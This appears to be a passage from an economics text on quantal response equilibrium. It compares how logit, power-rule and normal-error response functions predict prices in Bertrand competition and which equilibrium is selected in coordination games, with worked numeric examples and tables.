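None of these results from Vienna is evidence for or against IIA, because each player had two actions and IIA restricts nothing when only one menu contains both. Different response functions can still give different predictions in such games.

Bayer, Dong and Wu (2019), in *The impact of the number of sellers on quantal response equilibrium predictions*, compare two response functions, logit and the *power rule*, in *Bertrand competition*, where sellers of identical goods post prices and buyers go to the cheapest. The power rule makes an action's probability proportional to its expected payoff raised to a fixed power. They show that adding sellers always lowers the average posted price under the power rule but can raise it under logit.

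In a small example of this, each seller charges either €6 or €10 and has no costs. A single buyer takes the lowest price, and sellers who tie are equally likely to make the sale. The table uses λ = 1 for logit and a power of 1/2 for the power rule.

| Sellers | Logit: sellers charging €10 | Logit: average price | Power rule: sellers charging €10 | Power rule: average price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
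| 2 | 5.2% | €6.21 | 41.0% | €7.64 |
| 3 | 10.1% | €6.40 | 15.8% | €6.63 |
| 10 | 29.8% | €7.19 | 0% | €6.00 |

Under logit, the absolute difference in expected profit determines how often sellers choose the worse price. With two sellers, charging €6 earns about €2.90 more on average than charging €10. With ten, each seller rarely makes the sale at any price, so the difference shrinks to about €0.86 and sellers become more careless. Under the power rule only the ratio of the profits matters. More rivals make a sale at €10 less likely relative to a sale at €6, so sellers move towards the lower price. (With two or three sellers the power rule also has an equilibrium in which nobody charges €10, because an action that earns nothing gets no weight. The table shows the other one.)

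Both rules satisfy IIA when expected payoffs are fixed, and both can come from i.i.d. Gumbel errors, added to profit for logit and to the logarithm of profit for the power rule. Their opposite predictions therefore come from the scale on which people make errors. In support of the power rule, Goeree and colleagues point out that a 25-cent error is unlikely in a decision about pennies but common in one about hundreds of dollars. They also cite an experiment by Susan Laury and Charles Holt in which choices became no less noisy as the stakes rose from a few dollars to several hundred, and the power rule fitted better than logit. The bracketing theorem favours logit, but only for people who simply add up payoffs from unrelated games. An economist who uses QRE to predict the effect of a new competitor needs evidence on how errors change with the stakes, because the theory doesn't determine even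 the direction of the effect.

### Which equilibrium the noise selects

Sometimes the shape of the error distribution makes no difference. Suppose two friends get 2 each if they meet at café A, 1 each if they meet at café B, and nothing if they miss each other. Their play starts out completely random and gradually becomes less noisy. When the other friend is equally likely to be at either café, A is the better choice, so monotonicity requires each friend to choose A more than half the time. The probability of choosing A therefore stays above one half as the noise falls. The only Nash equilibrium in that range is the one where both choose A, so every regular QRE path leads there, whether the errors are logit, probit or something else.

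In games with three actions, additive errors can make some Nash equilibria impossible to approximate. In one Nash equilibrium of Velez and Brown's game, player 1 chooses a, b and c with probabilities 0, 0.4 and 0.6, and player 2 chooses the better action. Monotone behaviour can come arbitrarily close to this equilibrium, but no monotone structural QRE comes near it, because b's probability is above 1/3. A theorist who uses vanishing additive noise to discard implausible equilibria would therefore discard this one.

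Logit and probit can also select opposite equilibria, even when everyone has only two actions. Suppose three colleagues each use either email or a new app. Email is always worth 3. The app is worth 5 to someone if at least one other colleague uses it, and 0 otherwise. There are Nash equilibria where everyone uses email and where everyone uses the app. From time to time, a randomly chosen colleague reconsiders. They add a fresh random error to each option's payoff, given what the other two are using, and take the option with the higher total. This is a model of adjustment over time rather than a QRE, because people respond to what the others are currently doing.

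For the group to leave email, one person has to make a mistake that lowers their payoff by 3. For it to leave the app, two people in succession have to make mistakes that each lower their own payoff by 2. At high precision, the probability of a logit mistake falls exponentially with the loss, so the group leaves email more easily, because 3 is less than 2 + 2. With normal errors, the probability falls exponentially with the square of the loss, so the group leaves the app more easily, because 4 + 4 is less than 9.

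In the long run, the time all three people are on the app, divided by the time all three are on email, equals the product of three odds. These are the odds that a person picks the app when none, one or both of the others use it. For logit, the product is exp(−3λ) × exp(2λ) × exp(2λ), or exp(λ). The table compares this with the product for normal errors of the same variance.

| λ | Logit: time on app per unit of time on email | Normal errors: time on app per unit of time on email |
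|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 55 | 0.70 |
| 6 | 403 | 0.05 |

The two models differ on which equilibrium is more common only when mistakes are extremely rare. At λ = 4, a person mistakenly leaves email about 6 times in a million under logit and about twice in 100 billion with normal errors. No experiment would last long enough to detect the difference, and a real group would almost certainly stay with whichever option it started on. At the noise levels common in laboratories, the app equilibrium is more common in both models.
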